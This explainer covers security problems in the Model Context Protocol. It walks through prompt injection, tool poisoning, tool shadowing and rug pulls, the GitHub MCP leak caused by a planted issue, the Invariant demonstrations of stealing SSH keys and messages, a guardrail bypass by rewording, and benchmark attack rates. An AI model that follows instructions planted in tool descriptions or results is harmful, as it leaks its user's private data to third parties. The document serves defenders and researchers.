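# The Model Context Protocol security debate: tool poisoning and the GitHub MCP exploit

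## How the Model Context Protocol connects a model to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools and data sources. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released it in November 2024, and it has become the common way to let a language model read a mailbox or query a database. In April and May 2025, the Zurich firm Invariant Labs showed two ways to make an MCP-connected assistant act against its user. The first hid instructions in the tool description that the model reads, and the second put them in a public post on the code-hosting site GitHub. Both attacks worked through the protocol's ordinary messages, without a stolen password.

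### Origins and use

A language model on its own only produces text. If a user asks it to prepare a meeting, it will suggest opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email, but the user has to carry out those steps. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes the user in this role as the model's hands. Developers were already connecting models to tools before MCP, but each application needed its own connector for each service. *MCP Explained*, an introductory guide, gives the example of ten applications and ten tools, which could require a hundred separate integrations. With a shared standard, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, for a total of twenty implementations.

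*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) traces MCP to the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers and the two spent a few months building it. In December 2025 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation. Programmers build MCP clients and servers with code libraries called software development kits. Soria Parra and Delimarsky count more than 700 million downloads of MCP's kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from a little over 90 million a month a year earlier.

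Downloads are a loose measure of use, since an automated build can fetch the same library many times a day, but figures on actual use support the same conclusion. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls through MCP in August 2026 as in January. It does not give the January level, so a small base may explain much of the increase. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that millions of people a day use the servers in Claude's directory.

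The number of available servers has grown too. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) listed 78,140 servers on December 5, 2026, nearly all from the official registry. The tracker could not find an install count for about two thirds of them. A user looking for a tool therefore chooses from a very large catalogue, much of it by unfamiliar authors.

### One request, step by step

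An exchange involves a user, a client, a model, and one or more servers. The user types a request into the client, an application such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The client runs the model and connects it to the servers, which are programs that offer tools. Despite the name, many MCP servers are small programs on the user's own computer, though companies also run remote ones.

The term "client" has two meanings in this debate. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the application a "host" and uses "client" for the component inside it that holds the connection to a single server. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison uses "client" for the whole application in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025), a central text in the debate. His usage is simpler to follow.

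Now let a user who has connected a calendar server type: "What is on my calendar today?"

The client first has to know what its servers can do. It sends each of them a `tools/list` request, or reuses a recent answer that it has stored, and each server returns definitions of its tools. The calendar server's answer might include this one:

```json
{
  "name": "list_events",
  "description": "List the events in the user's calendar for one day",
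  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "date": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Day to list, as YYYY-MM-DD"
      }
    },
    "required": ["date"]
  }
}
```

The name identifies the tool. The input schema specifies which arguments a call must supply, in a form that software can check. The server's developer writes the description in free prose. *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification, defines this field as a "human-readable description of functionality", but it matters mainly because the model has little other information to use when choosing a tool.

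Next the descriptions enter the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next words. According to the Model Context Protocol overview, the client combines the tools of all connected servers into one list for the model. The calendar tool's description therefore appears alongside text from every other server the user has installed. Clients with many servers can load tools as needed instead of all at once, so a description may arrive later, but it still comes from the same author.

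The model now has the user's question and the list of tools in front of it, and it produces a request to call `list_events` with today's date. It cannot run anything itself. Its output is text, which the client intercepts. At this point the client may show the user a dialog and wait for approval. If the user agrees, or if the client does not ask, the client sends the call to the server:

```json
{
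  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_events",
    "arguments": { "date": "2026-12-04" }
  }
}
```

(Real messages also carry an identifier and some metadata, such as the protocol version.) The server runs its code to fetch the day's events, using the access the user granted during setup, and returns them as text. The client adds that text to the model's context, and the model answers that the user has a budget review at 9:30 and a call at 2:00.

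For bigger requests, the model repeats this loop several times. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example, helping a user prepare for a meeting may take calls to check the calendar, find Slack messages and related emails, and read documents in Google Drive. The industry uses the term "agent" for a model that chooses and makes calls in this way until it has finished a task.

In 2025, the client and server began with a handshake in which they settled on a protocol version and declared which features they supported. The July 2026 revision removed the handshake (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a client may send an optional `server/discover` request to learn about a server beforehand. This is the current revision, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) sets the next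 for March 30, 2027.

Removing the handshake changes little for the security debate. An earlier edition of the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, which still begins with the handshake, describes the same two messages for listing and calling tools as the current edition, and its tool definitions have the same free-text description. Outside text can still enter the model's context the way it did in 2025.

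### Where a stranger's text reaches the model

By the end of the calendar request, the context holds one line from the user, some standing instructions from the client's maker, the tool description, and the result. The description and the result both came from outside, the first before the call and the second after it.

The server's author writes a tool's description, and the model can read it even if the user never asks for anything that needs the tool. The tool's result, however, can contain text by almost anyone. For example, an honest calendar server will return the title and notes of an invitation exactly as the sender typed them. Inspecting a server's code before installing it therefore gives a user some protection against a malicious description but none against a malicious invitation.

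Servers recently gained another way to supply text. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) introduces "skills", written guidance that a server publishes alongside its tools and that Claude loads when a task needs it. Skills update with the server, so the guidance can change without the user installing anything.

### Prompt injection

This is dangerous because the model does not reliably treat outside text purely as information. In a prompt injection attack, the model follows instructions contained in text it reads as part of its work.

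Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

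Language models have no such separation. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything eventually "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments that a model processes. The user's question, the tool descriptions and the stranger's invitation all end up in that one sequence. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the user's words priority. This lowers the odds that an attack succeeds, but the model will not always follow that priority. Willison points out that models do not behave identically every time, and that an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways.

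Another difficulty, which better labels would not remove, is that users often want the model to act on instructions it finds in documents. Someone who asks an assistant to get everything ready for a two o'clock call may well want it to follow the line in the invitation that asks participants to read a report beforehand. Whether the model should treat a sentence as an instruction or as content depends on what the user wanted, which may not be clear from the sentence itself.

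People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. In jailbreaking, the user tries to persuade the model to break its own rules, for instance by giving a recipe for napalm, and success mostly embarrasses the model's maker. In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is usually the victim. Willison worries that developers who confuse the two will dismiss prompt injection as someone else's public-relations problem, when it puts their own customers' data at risk.

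### The confused deputy

The harm an injected instruction can do depends on what the agent can do, which is typically whatever its user has allowed. An agent that follows such an instruction is what computer security calls a confused deputy, a program that holds authority on behalf of one party and uses it on the instructions of another. Willison says language models are "extremely vulnerable" to confused deputy attacks because they will trust any sufficiently convincing text.

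For example, a calendar service would deny a stranger's request to read the user's appointments, but the stranger can still send the user an invitation. Below an ordinary agenda, the invitation's notes might ask the assistant to copy the week's appointments into a new event and invite an outside address. If the model follows these instructions, and the server also has a tool for creating events, the client sends a well-formed call. The server presents the user's own credentials, so the calendar service creates the event.

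The request has correctly passed every check. Access control verifies whose credentials accompany a request, and these are the right ones, but it cannot determine whose idea the request was.

### What an approval dialog shows

The remaining safeguard is the user, who knows what they asked for. The specification recommends that a human be able to refuse a tool call, but leaves the design of the dialog to each client. A typical dialog shows the tool's name and arguments, with buttons to run or cancel the call. That is enough information to decide on a simple call, such as `list_events` with today's date.

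The dialog is less adequate against deception. It shows the proposed call but not the passage in the context that led the model to propose it, and it doesn't have to show the tool's description. In April 2025 Willison wrote that some clients showed descriptions at first but didn't notify users when a server later changed them.

Users can miss even the arguments shown in the dialog. Cursor at that time hid horizontal scroll bars by default, so a long run of spaces could push the incriminating part of a message out of view. An attacker could also instruct the model to encode the data first, making it unreadable even when fully visible. And the dialog shows only what the client sends to the server, not what the server's code then does with it, such as passing it on to someone else.

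Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before every MCP call by default. *Managing MCP permissions in Claude Code*, a help page from Spendesk, which offers its own MCP tools, describes customers "clicking 'Allow' over and over" and offers to explain how to stop it. People probably pay less attention to these dialogs as the requests repeat, though one vendor's help page doesn't measure how carefully they read them.

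Clients let people turn off approval prompts. According to an Anthropic help page, an administrator can set a tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" in Claude's settings for organizations. A sensible administrator might allow reading email and block sending it. But a tool set to "Always allow" runs without an approval prompt, regardless of who triggered the call, and some agents now work with no user present. Under the draft file-transfer extension that the Model Context Protocol blog presented in November 2026, the application asks the user before it sends a file, and if no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether to send it.

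## Tool poisoning: instructions hidden in a tool's description

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description. A server's author adds instructions for the model to the description and relies on the user not reading them. The name comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, published on April 1, 2025. Because the client loads descriptions before the model chooses a tool, the instructions can take effect even if the model never calls the poisoned tool.

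To poison a tool's description, an attacker has to run a server that the user connects to, or take one over. The poisoned text then enters the model's context in every conversation for which the client loads the tool. Injecting instructions through a tool's results, as Invariant did in its GitHub demonstration in May 2025, is easier because the attacker does not need a server.

Attack texts written for tool results don't transfer easily to tool descriptions. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took instructions that an older benchmark plants in tool results and put them in descriptions. Against the small open model Qwen3-8b, with its reasoning mode on, these worked 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written for descriptions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may act on a bare command in a result because it has only just read it, whereas a description is one of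 many and a bare command there doesn't tell the model when to act. They say a good poisoned description states when to act, what to do and a plausible reason for doing it.

### The adding tool and the diverted emails

In its first test, Invariant connected Cursor to a tool that adds two numbers. The tool also took a third argument, a piece of text with no obvious use. In the tool's description, Invariant told the model to read two private files and put their contents in this argument, on the pretext that the tool would otherwise fail. One file was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often contains their credentials. The other was the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers. Invariant also told the model not to mention the files and to talk about the mathematics of addition instead.

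The model had read the whole description and followed the hidden instructions in it. The user saw a dialog with a short tool name and a button to approve the call, and even the dialog's expanded view left out the SSH key.

A poisoned description gives a malicious server a way to use the agent's access to reach files the server can't read itself, such as the user's SSH key. Remote servers are in this position, and so are local servers that the user has locked in a sandbox. A malicious local server outside a sandbox can often read the key directly, without fooling a model.

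In the second test, Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and to a malicious one that again offered to add numbers. This time the adding tool's description contained a false instruction that every email had to go to a certain address, with the real recipient named in the body, to avoid a technical problem. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, the agent sent the message to the attacker.

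Invariant calls this tool shadowing. Nobody had called the adding tool, and the email server was not malicious. But the model received both tools' descriptions together and treated the false rule as part of the email tool's instructions. The user saw an ordinary call to a trusted tool. The attacker's address appeared among the arguments, but the agent did not mention the change anywhere else.

### A tool that changed after approval

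In both tests, a user who insisted on reading the description beforehand could have caught the attack. Reading it beforehand would not have helped in Invariant Labs' next demonstration. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 7, 2025) describes an agent connected to a user's WhatsApp account and to a second server that offered a random fact of the day. When the user installed the second server, it supplied a harmless one-line description, which the user approved. The next time the server started, it gave the model a different description that the user had not approved, a technique called a rug pull.

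The new description shadowed WhatsApp's sending tool with instructions to change the recipient to the attacker's number and append the messages that the model had fetched earlier in the conversation. When the user next sent a greeting, the approval dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and the greeting. The stolen messages were in the same field as the greeting, pushed off-screen by a run of spaces. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent the theft because the message left through the user's own account. A sandbox around the malicious server would not have prevented it either, because that server's code never touched the messages.

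Two days later Invariant added a version that needed no malicious server. The attacker only had to send the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. The text from the first version failed there, and the model followed the message only after Invariant made it imitate the end of a data record. Invariant found this attack slightly harder overall and guessed that models learn to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. If so, models are more likely to follow a poisoned description, but the attacker must first get a malicious server installed.

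### Three remedies, and who was selling them

Invariant recommended that clients show users the full descriptions, pin the versions of servers and tools, and put barriers between servers.

Showing users full tool descriptions would let anyone who read them before approval spot the malicious adding tool. It would also expose the email trick, since there is no reason for an adding tool's description to mention email. But a user with a dozen servers would have a lot of tedious text to read, and in the WhatsApp case the description was harmless when the user approved it.

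Pinning guards against rug pulls, in which a tool's description changes after the user has approved it. The client stores a fingerprint of the approved description and, if the text changes, stops or asks for approval again. Pinning doesn't protect against a description that was malicious from the start. Willison thought that clients could at least prevent rug pulls by showing users the descriptions and alerting them to any change. Yet almost a year later, *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, still reported that clients gave no such alert.

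Barriers between servers would stop one server's description from controlling calls to another, which would block both the diverted emails and the WhatsApp theft. They would not have stopped the first attack, in which the agent read local files and sent them to the server whose tool it was calling. They are also the hardest of the three to build, because clients put all descriptions into one context and users often want an agent to carry data from one service to another.

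Invariant had a commercial interest in the issue. Its notification gave its own products as an example of such a barrier. On April 11, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) launched an open-source scanner that pins descriptions and looks for shadowing, and invited readers to sign up for Guardrails, the firm's security platform. The notification also named Anthropic, OpenAI and Zapier as susceptible, although both of its experiments used Cursor.

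Evidence for the attack also comes from outside Invariant. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues rebuilt Invariant's adding tool as one of four attacks on seven clients, described in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). Five of the seven clients did not check descriptions for suspicious content. Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline displayed every argument in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones.

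### How often models comply

Invariant demonstrated that tool poisoning can work but did not report success rates. MCPTox was the first large attempt to measure them. Wang and colleagues wrote 1,348 test cases for 45 real servers with 353 tools. Each case paired a harmless request with a poisoned tool. They gave both to a model along with the server's genuine tools and recorded which call the model proposed. An attack counted as successful if the model tried to use a genuine tool for the attacker's purpose.

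The mean attack success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered an argument of a tool call the user wanted, as in the email test, succeeded more often (46.7%) than attacks that provoked an unwanted call. Models almost never refused, and the highest refusal rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, was under 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the hidden instruction.

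These figures are from August 2025 and the models are old. Wang and colleagues' conclusion from the figures, that more capable models are often easier to poison because they follow instructions better, has not held up well.

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models against 25 types of attack, with five variants of each and three runs per variant, for 3,375 trials. Attack success rates ranged from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3, with a mean of 64.4%.

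Birhan and colleagues tested every model in the same bare agent loop, without the safeguards that a commercial client might add, so their 64.4% figure does not measure the risk to someone using a finished product. It is not the success rate of tool poisoning either, because it includes attacks that the model cannot see. One of these, which redirects the network connection to the attacker's machine, succeeded every time against every model because a model's judgment cannot prevent it.

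The appendix gives separate figures, but its labels differ from Invariant's:

| Label in COPEX | What the attacker does | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter poisoning | Uses descriptions to redirect or alter the user's arguments | 43.0% |
| Dependency injection | Uses descriptions to demand needless calls beforehand | 51.9% |
| Tool poisoning | Fabricates validation results to get past security checks | 26.7% |
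| Tool shadowing | Registers tools that shadow legitimate ones | 0.7% |
| Rug pull | Changes a tool's behavior after gaining trust | 56.3% |

Parameter poisoning is the closest match to Invariant's email test, and dependency injection is the closest to its demand to read files before adding. The row called "tool poisoning" measures something else. The mean success rates for the two matching attacks are around 43% and 52%, but results vary widely between models. Parameter poisoning never worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and always worked on Gemini 3.1, though these percentages are rough because each model had only 15 trials.

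Birhan and colleagues also tested a defense in which a second model screened the user's request, the tool definitions and the results. On a subset of eight attacks, it cut the mean success rate from 80.6% to 41.2%. Almost none of that reduction came from the two description attacks. Dependency injection succeeded as often as before against three of the four models tested, and parameter poisoning became more successful against one model and less successful against another. Each of these figures comes from five trials, so the changes may be noise, but there is little sign that the screening model detected poisoned descriptions.

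The best evidence on current models comes from *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026). In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models through 12 setups: 11 frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and a direct connection to the model. Each agent had access to an honest server, a malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret. The researchers ran the agents' tool calls and logged every request that reached a web server standing in for the attacker's.

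Across 45 attack scenarios, most of which used poisoned tool descriptions, attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 12.4%.

The 22.9% success rate includes more than completed thefts. In about 65% of the successful attacks, the evidence was a tool call that served the attacker, with no recorded network contact. The secret demonstrably arrived in 255 cases, or under 3% of all scored trials. That share underestimates theft because many calls went to dummy tools that could not transmit anything.

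The frameworks added almost no resistance. None deliberately inspected tool descriptions, and nine of the twelve setups fell between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it rejects two tools with the same name, which incidentally blocked some of the attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that the choice of model matters most, whereas Huang and colleagues had concluded that the choice of client matters more. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two studies compared different things. Huang and colleagues compared finished applications and mostly used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they could learn little about the effect of changing models. Shaikh and Montaruli compared libraries, which may not include an approval dialog or any other protection for the user.

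The newest Claude models were much harder to poison than their predecessors. Attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.9% of the time against Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 trials (42%), compared with the 3% refusal rate of 2025. However, attacks succeeded twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against the older Mistral Large 2. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 pointed out the injection but still made the tool call the attacker wanted.

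A rate as low as 0.4% is good evidence that a model resists known attacks, but weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker who adapts. Shaikh and Montaruli used published techniques and gave every model the same texts. A model may have been trained on similar attacks, and a real attacker could keep rewriting a description until it worked on the model in question.

### Poisoned descriptions outside the laboratory

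Surveys of public servers give very different estimates of how common poisoned descriptions are. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 open-source servers that put the rate of tool poisoning at 5.5%. *Exposed by Design* (2026) lists 47 of 414 internet-facing servers, or 11%, under tool poisoning. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found suspicious tool metadata in only 18 servers, after extracting tools from about 31,000 listings in four registries. Some of those 18 seemed innocent, with descriptions that merely told the model to use another tool.

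The low count is probably closer to the true number of deliberate attacks. Automated scanners produce many false alarms, and *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a finding that fewer than half of sampled alerts survive a manual check. For example, a simple scanner built by Shaikh and Montaruli flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they legitimately directed the model to a neighboring tool. The same scanner missed 25 of the 45 attack scenarios, so a clean scan is also weak evidence that a description is safe.

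Rug pulls are even harder to count. According to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, a study that followed 19,099 servers for 89 days found that only 8.6% rewrote their descriptions. The study tracked descriptions in a registry, though, and a server can send the model a different one. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how often live tools change. If they change as rarely as the registry descriptions, pinning would cause few interruptions.

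The best-documented malicious server carried its attack in its code rather than in a tool's description. According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer released version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, a package that lets an agent send email, on September 17, 2025. He had copied the code from the official project of the same name. The security firm Koi found that the new version contained one extra line, which sent a blind copy of every email to an address he controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, confirms the version and the method.

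Here the theft happened in the server's code, after the model had made a proper call. Neither the model nor the user had anything suspicious to read, and a fingerprint of the tool's description would not have changed. Pinning the package version, which Invariant had also recommended, would have kept existing users on the harmless release. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, estimated the damage at some 300 organizations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on a guess that a fifth of weekly downloads were in active use.

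Microsoft (2026) comes closest to reporting actual tool poisoning. On June 30 its security researchers published an illustrative scenario in which a finance department's agent uses an outside server to check invoices. Someone changes the tool's description on that server, and the agent begins to attach a summary of thirty unpaid invoices to its requests. The analyst, who asked a routine question about a supplier, sees a normal answer. Microsoft writes that the scenario reflects techniques "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents". It names no affected organization, citing its disclosure policy, and doesn't say how many incidents it saw. Much of the rest of the post recommends Microsoft's own security products. Microsoft may well have seen such attacks, but readers can't tell from the post whether any of them succeeded in stealing data.

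## The GitHub data leak and the lethal trifecta argument

Invariant Labs' demonstration of May 2025 used only GitHub's official server, and the attacker needed nothing more than a GitHub account.

GitHub keeps software projects in repositories, some public and some private. In a public repository, anyone with an account can open an issue, a post that reports a bug or asks for something. A pull request proposes a change to the repository's files, and if the repository is public, so is the pull request. GitHub's MCP server gives an agent tools to read and write repository files, issues and pull requests. The server uses the user's own access, so the agent can also read private repositories unless the user restricts that access.

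### The planted issue

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 26, 2025) describes a test account with several private repositories and one public one, which contained a simple Pacman game. Invariant planted an issue in the public repository that read like a fan's suggestion. It complained that the game's author deserved more recognition and proposed reading the README (the introductory file) of each of the author's repositories, then adding a section about the author and a list of their other projects to the game's README. It also said the author didn't care about privacy.

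The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the game's open issues. The agent found the planted one, read the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public repository. The pull request contained the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, so the attack works only if the user has chosen "Always Allow" or approves a pull request without reading it. Invariant argued that many users do choose "Always Allow".

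Every tool in this chain was trustworthy. GitHub's server returned the issue as the stranger wrote it, fetched files the user was entitled to read, and opened a pull request with the user's credentials. Reading every tool description and pinning every version would not have made the user any safer. Invariant calls this a toxic agent flow, meaning that untrusted content triggers a harmful sequence of calls to trusted tools.

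Invariant described the problem as a "critical vulnerability" in GitHub's integration, yet wrote that GitHub's server code had no flaw. The two statements are compatible if the vulnerability lies in the combination of model, permissions and tools. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* likewise reported that everything was working as designed. Still, people usually expect a product's maker to patch a critical vulnerability, and Invariant said GitHub could not do so alone.

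heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* put part of the blame on careless users and part on MCP, whose design it said ignored security. But its examples, session identifiers in web addresses and weak guidance on authentication, played no role in this leak.

### Five ways to break the chain

For the leak to happen, the agent had to read a stranger's text, read private repositories and publish what it found. Preventing any one of these would have stopped the leak, but each restriction has drawbacks.

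The simplest measure is to limit the agent's access token, the credential it presents to GitHub, to the Pacman repository. GitHub would then have blocked access to the private files. GitHub (2026) advises users of its server to grant only the permissions they need and to keep separate tokens for separate projects. This is less convenient, since the user has to manage several tokens, and it rules out tasks that span repositories.

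Invariant proposed a rule that an agent may use only one repository per session, enforced by software that watches the tool calls. Once the agent had read the game's issues, the rule would have blocked it from opening a private repository. The user could keep a broad token and work on a private project in another session, but couldn't do tasks that need two repositories at once. Invariant's example compares the repositories named in successive calls, but GitHub's search tool takes a free-text query instead of a repository name. Unless the full policy handles searches separately, they could still expose the names of private projects.

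Read-only mode removes the tools that change anything on GitHub. The agent could still have followed the planted issue and read the private files, but it could not have opened the pull request. This would have stopped the demonstrated leak, but not a leak through another server, such as one that sends email. Read-only mode also removes much of what people want a coding agent for. GitHub explains in its guide to the server that an agent in this mode can read code but can't push changes. About 17% of users turn it on, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

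GitHub's secret scanning, introduced in August 2025, would not have prevented this leak. It checks the inputs of tool calls in public repositories for credentials and blocks the call if it finds one, though the user can usually override the block. The leaked data included a salary and a plan to move to South America, neither of which is a credential, and GitHub acknowledged that the feature doesn't stop leaks of other private data. It does offer easy protection against credential theft, which is often more damaging because a stolen credential can give access to many other systems.

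In December 2025, GitHub added lockdown mode, which hides content in public repositories if the content's author lacks push access, the right to change the repository's files directly. A stranger's issue should therefore never reach the agent. However, GitHub's list of the tools that lockdown mode affects includes those for reading a single issue and its comments but not `list_issues`, which lists a repository's issues. If `list_issues` returns the text of each issue and lockdown mode doesn't filter it, the attack in the Pacman case could still work.

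Lockdown mode makes an agent less useful on a public project, where it usually needs to read strangers' issues. The Pacman user wanted the agent to look through the open issues, and in lockdown mode it would have seen only those from collaborators. GitHub lists sorting issues from the public as a reason to switch the mode off. The mode can also block issues it should let through. In Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), a tester without push access to a repository could not read an issue whose author probably had push access, apparently because the server wasn't allowed to check the author's permissions.

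When GitHub introduced lockdown mode, it also began removing invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues by default. This makes it harder to hide instructions from human readers, but it would not have removed the instructions in the Pacman issue, which were in plain English.

### Did the user grant too much access?

A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* considered the exploit less an attack than an ordinary permissions mistake by the user. The commenter argued that anyone who gives a model a credential should assume the model may do whatever the credential allows, and noted that GitHub lets users create tokens for a single repository.

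The objection is right about the demonstration, because the user asked about one public repository and the agent did not need access to the others. But the token stays the same even when different requests need different access. Suppose a developer maintains a public application that uses a private library. A task involving both requires access to both, but that access is excessive if the developer then asks only about public issues. Switching tokens before each request would solve this, but few people are likely to keep doing so, and it does not help when a single task needs both strangers' text and private code.

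GitHub's own automation later had the same problem. In *GitLost* (2026), Sasi Levi of the security firm Noma tested GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that runs an agent when something happens in a repository. Levi's workflow could read an organization's other repositories. An issue written to look like a request from a sales executive led the agent to post the contents of a private README as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by varying the wording. Nobody had to approve a tool call, because the workflow started automatically when someone assigned the issue.

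Noma sells protection for agents. Levi ran the test on repositories set up for the purpose, so it doesn't show that anyone lost data. The commenter could also reply that Levi's workflow had too much access, but the service offers access to other repositories as a setting, presumably because some organizations need it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a way to restrict which repositories and authors an agent can see. It also concedes that this filtering can't prevent leaks across repositories, because the system tracks where private data goes but doesn't yet block it.

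### Willison's argument

In a post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison called the Pacman attack an instance of the "lethal trifecta", and three weeks later he developed the idea into a general warning. The trifecta consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The argument has four premises:

1. An agent with all three capabilities can be made to steal its user's data if it follows an attacker's instructions.
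2. Models cannot reliably ignore instructions planted in the content they read.
3. MCP encourages users to combine tools from many sources, which brings the three capabilities together.
4. Once users combine tools themselves, no single vendor can close the gap.

If all four are true, users have to avoid the combination themselves, which is what Willison recommends.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Three measures would clearly or probably have stopped the Pacman leak by limiting private data or publication, and each removed one of the three capabilities or kept two of them apart. Lockdown mode removes the remaining capability, exposure to untrusted content. But it can be difficult to recognize when an agent has all three. Willison points out that a tool can send data out by loading an image from an attacker's website or by offering the user a link to click, so an agent that seems unable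 to communicate may still be able to leak data in a way nobody anticipated.

The premise also applies to agents that don't use MCP. The protocol's maintainers observe that a single injected instruction can cause a data leak if an agent has unrestricted access to a shell, the command line of the user's computer. A shell can read private files and open a network connection, so an attacker needs no other tool once hostile text reaches the model. The Model Context Protocol blog notes that the risk is the same whether the shell came through MCP or was built into the application.

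### Can models ignore planted instructions?

Willison's June 2025 estimate is too pessimistic for the best current models. He thought there was a "very good chance" that a model would obey a crude instruction planted on a web page. In Shaikh and Montaruli's July 2026 tests, which mostly used poisoned tool descriptions, attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time.

But the premise is about reliability, and a low success rate may not be enough protection when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance, an attacker who made 500 would succeed at least once about 87% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a text that fails against a model once will probably fail again, but Levi succeeded by changing the text. Willison similarly criticizes products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web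 security.

So the premise still holds, though with the best models it matters less than in 2025. How much it matters depends on what the agent can access. A small chance of a leak may be tolerable if the agent can only read a list of hobby projects, but may be too high if it can read a company's source code.

### Does MCP make it worse?

The Pacman leak required only one server, so it is poor evidence that combining tools from many sources is dangerous. Willison had worried about users who connect one server that reads private data, another that reads hostile text and perhaps a third that can send data out, but GitHub's server did all three.

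The protocol's maintainers nevertheless accept the premise. They write that what MCP adds is "the ease of assembling the chain" and that users routinely combine several servers in one session. They give no figures for how often those combinations include all three capabilities.

Combining tools was dangerous before MCP. In April 2025 Willison himself wrote that the vulnerabilities were "not inherent to the MCP protocol itself" and arise whenever a model with tools can read untrusted text. His later list of similar attacks supports this. It names 14 older cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025, and 11 of them predate MCP's release.

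A stronger claim is that MCP makes the same attack more likely to work. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tested this in *Breaking the Protocol* with 847 attack scenarios and three models from 2024. They ran the same tools both through MCP servers and through direct function calls, in which the application's own code runs the tool.

| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
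| Instructions in retrieved data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Attacks that spread between servers | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

The paper's headline claim is that MCP increases attack success by 23 to 41%. These figures are percentage points, and the range leaves out the smallest gap. The overall rate doubled. Elsewhere, the paper compares its MCP results with earlier benchmarks and reports an increase of only 7 to 15 points.

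The cause of the difference is also unclear. The planted texts were the same in both conditions, and it is not obvious why a model would follow them more often when they arrive through MCP. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the largest gap to the lack of barriers between servers, but an application that calls several tools directly can also put all their output into one context. The doubling is weak evidence against the protocol itself until someone repeats the experiment with current models and finds the mechanism.

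Other comparisons are mixed. In *Bridging AI and Software Security*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) ran 3,250 scenarios on seven models and found that attacks succeeded more often overall with function calling (73.5%) than with MCP (62.6%). Their total includes conventional software attacks, such as tampering with the data in a tool call, which MCP's separation of client and server made harder. MCP did worse on attacks aimed at the model, the kind that matters for Willison's argument, with a success rate of 68.3%. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), ordinary prompt injection worked about 20% of the time, while some attacks classed as MCP-based worked 39 to 46% of the time. Because these are different attacks, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the protocol.

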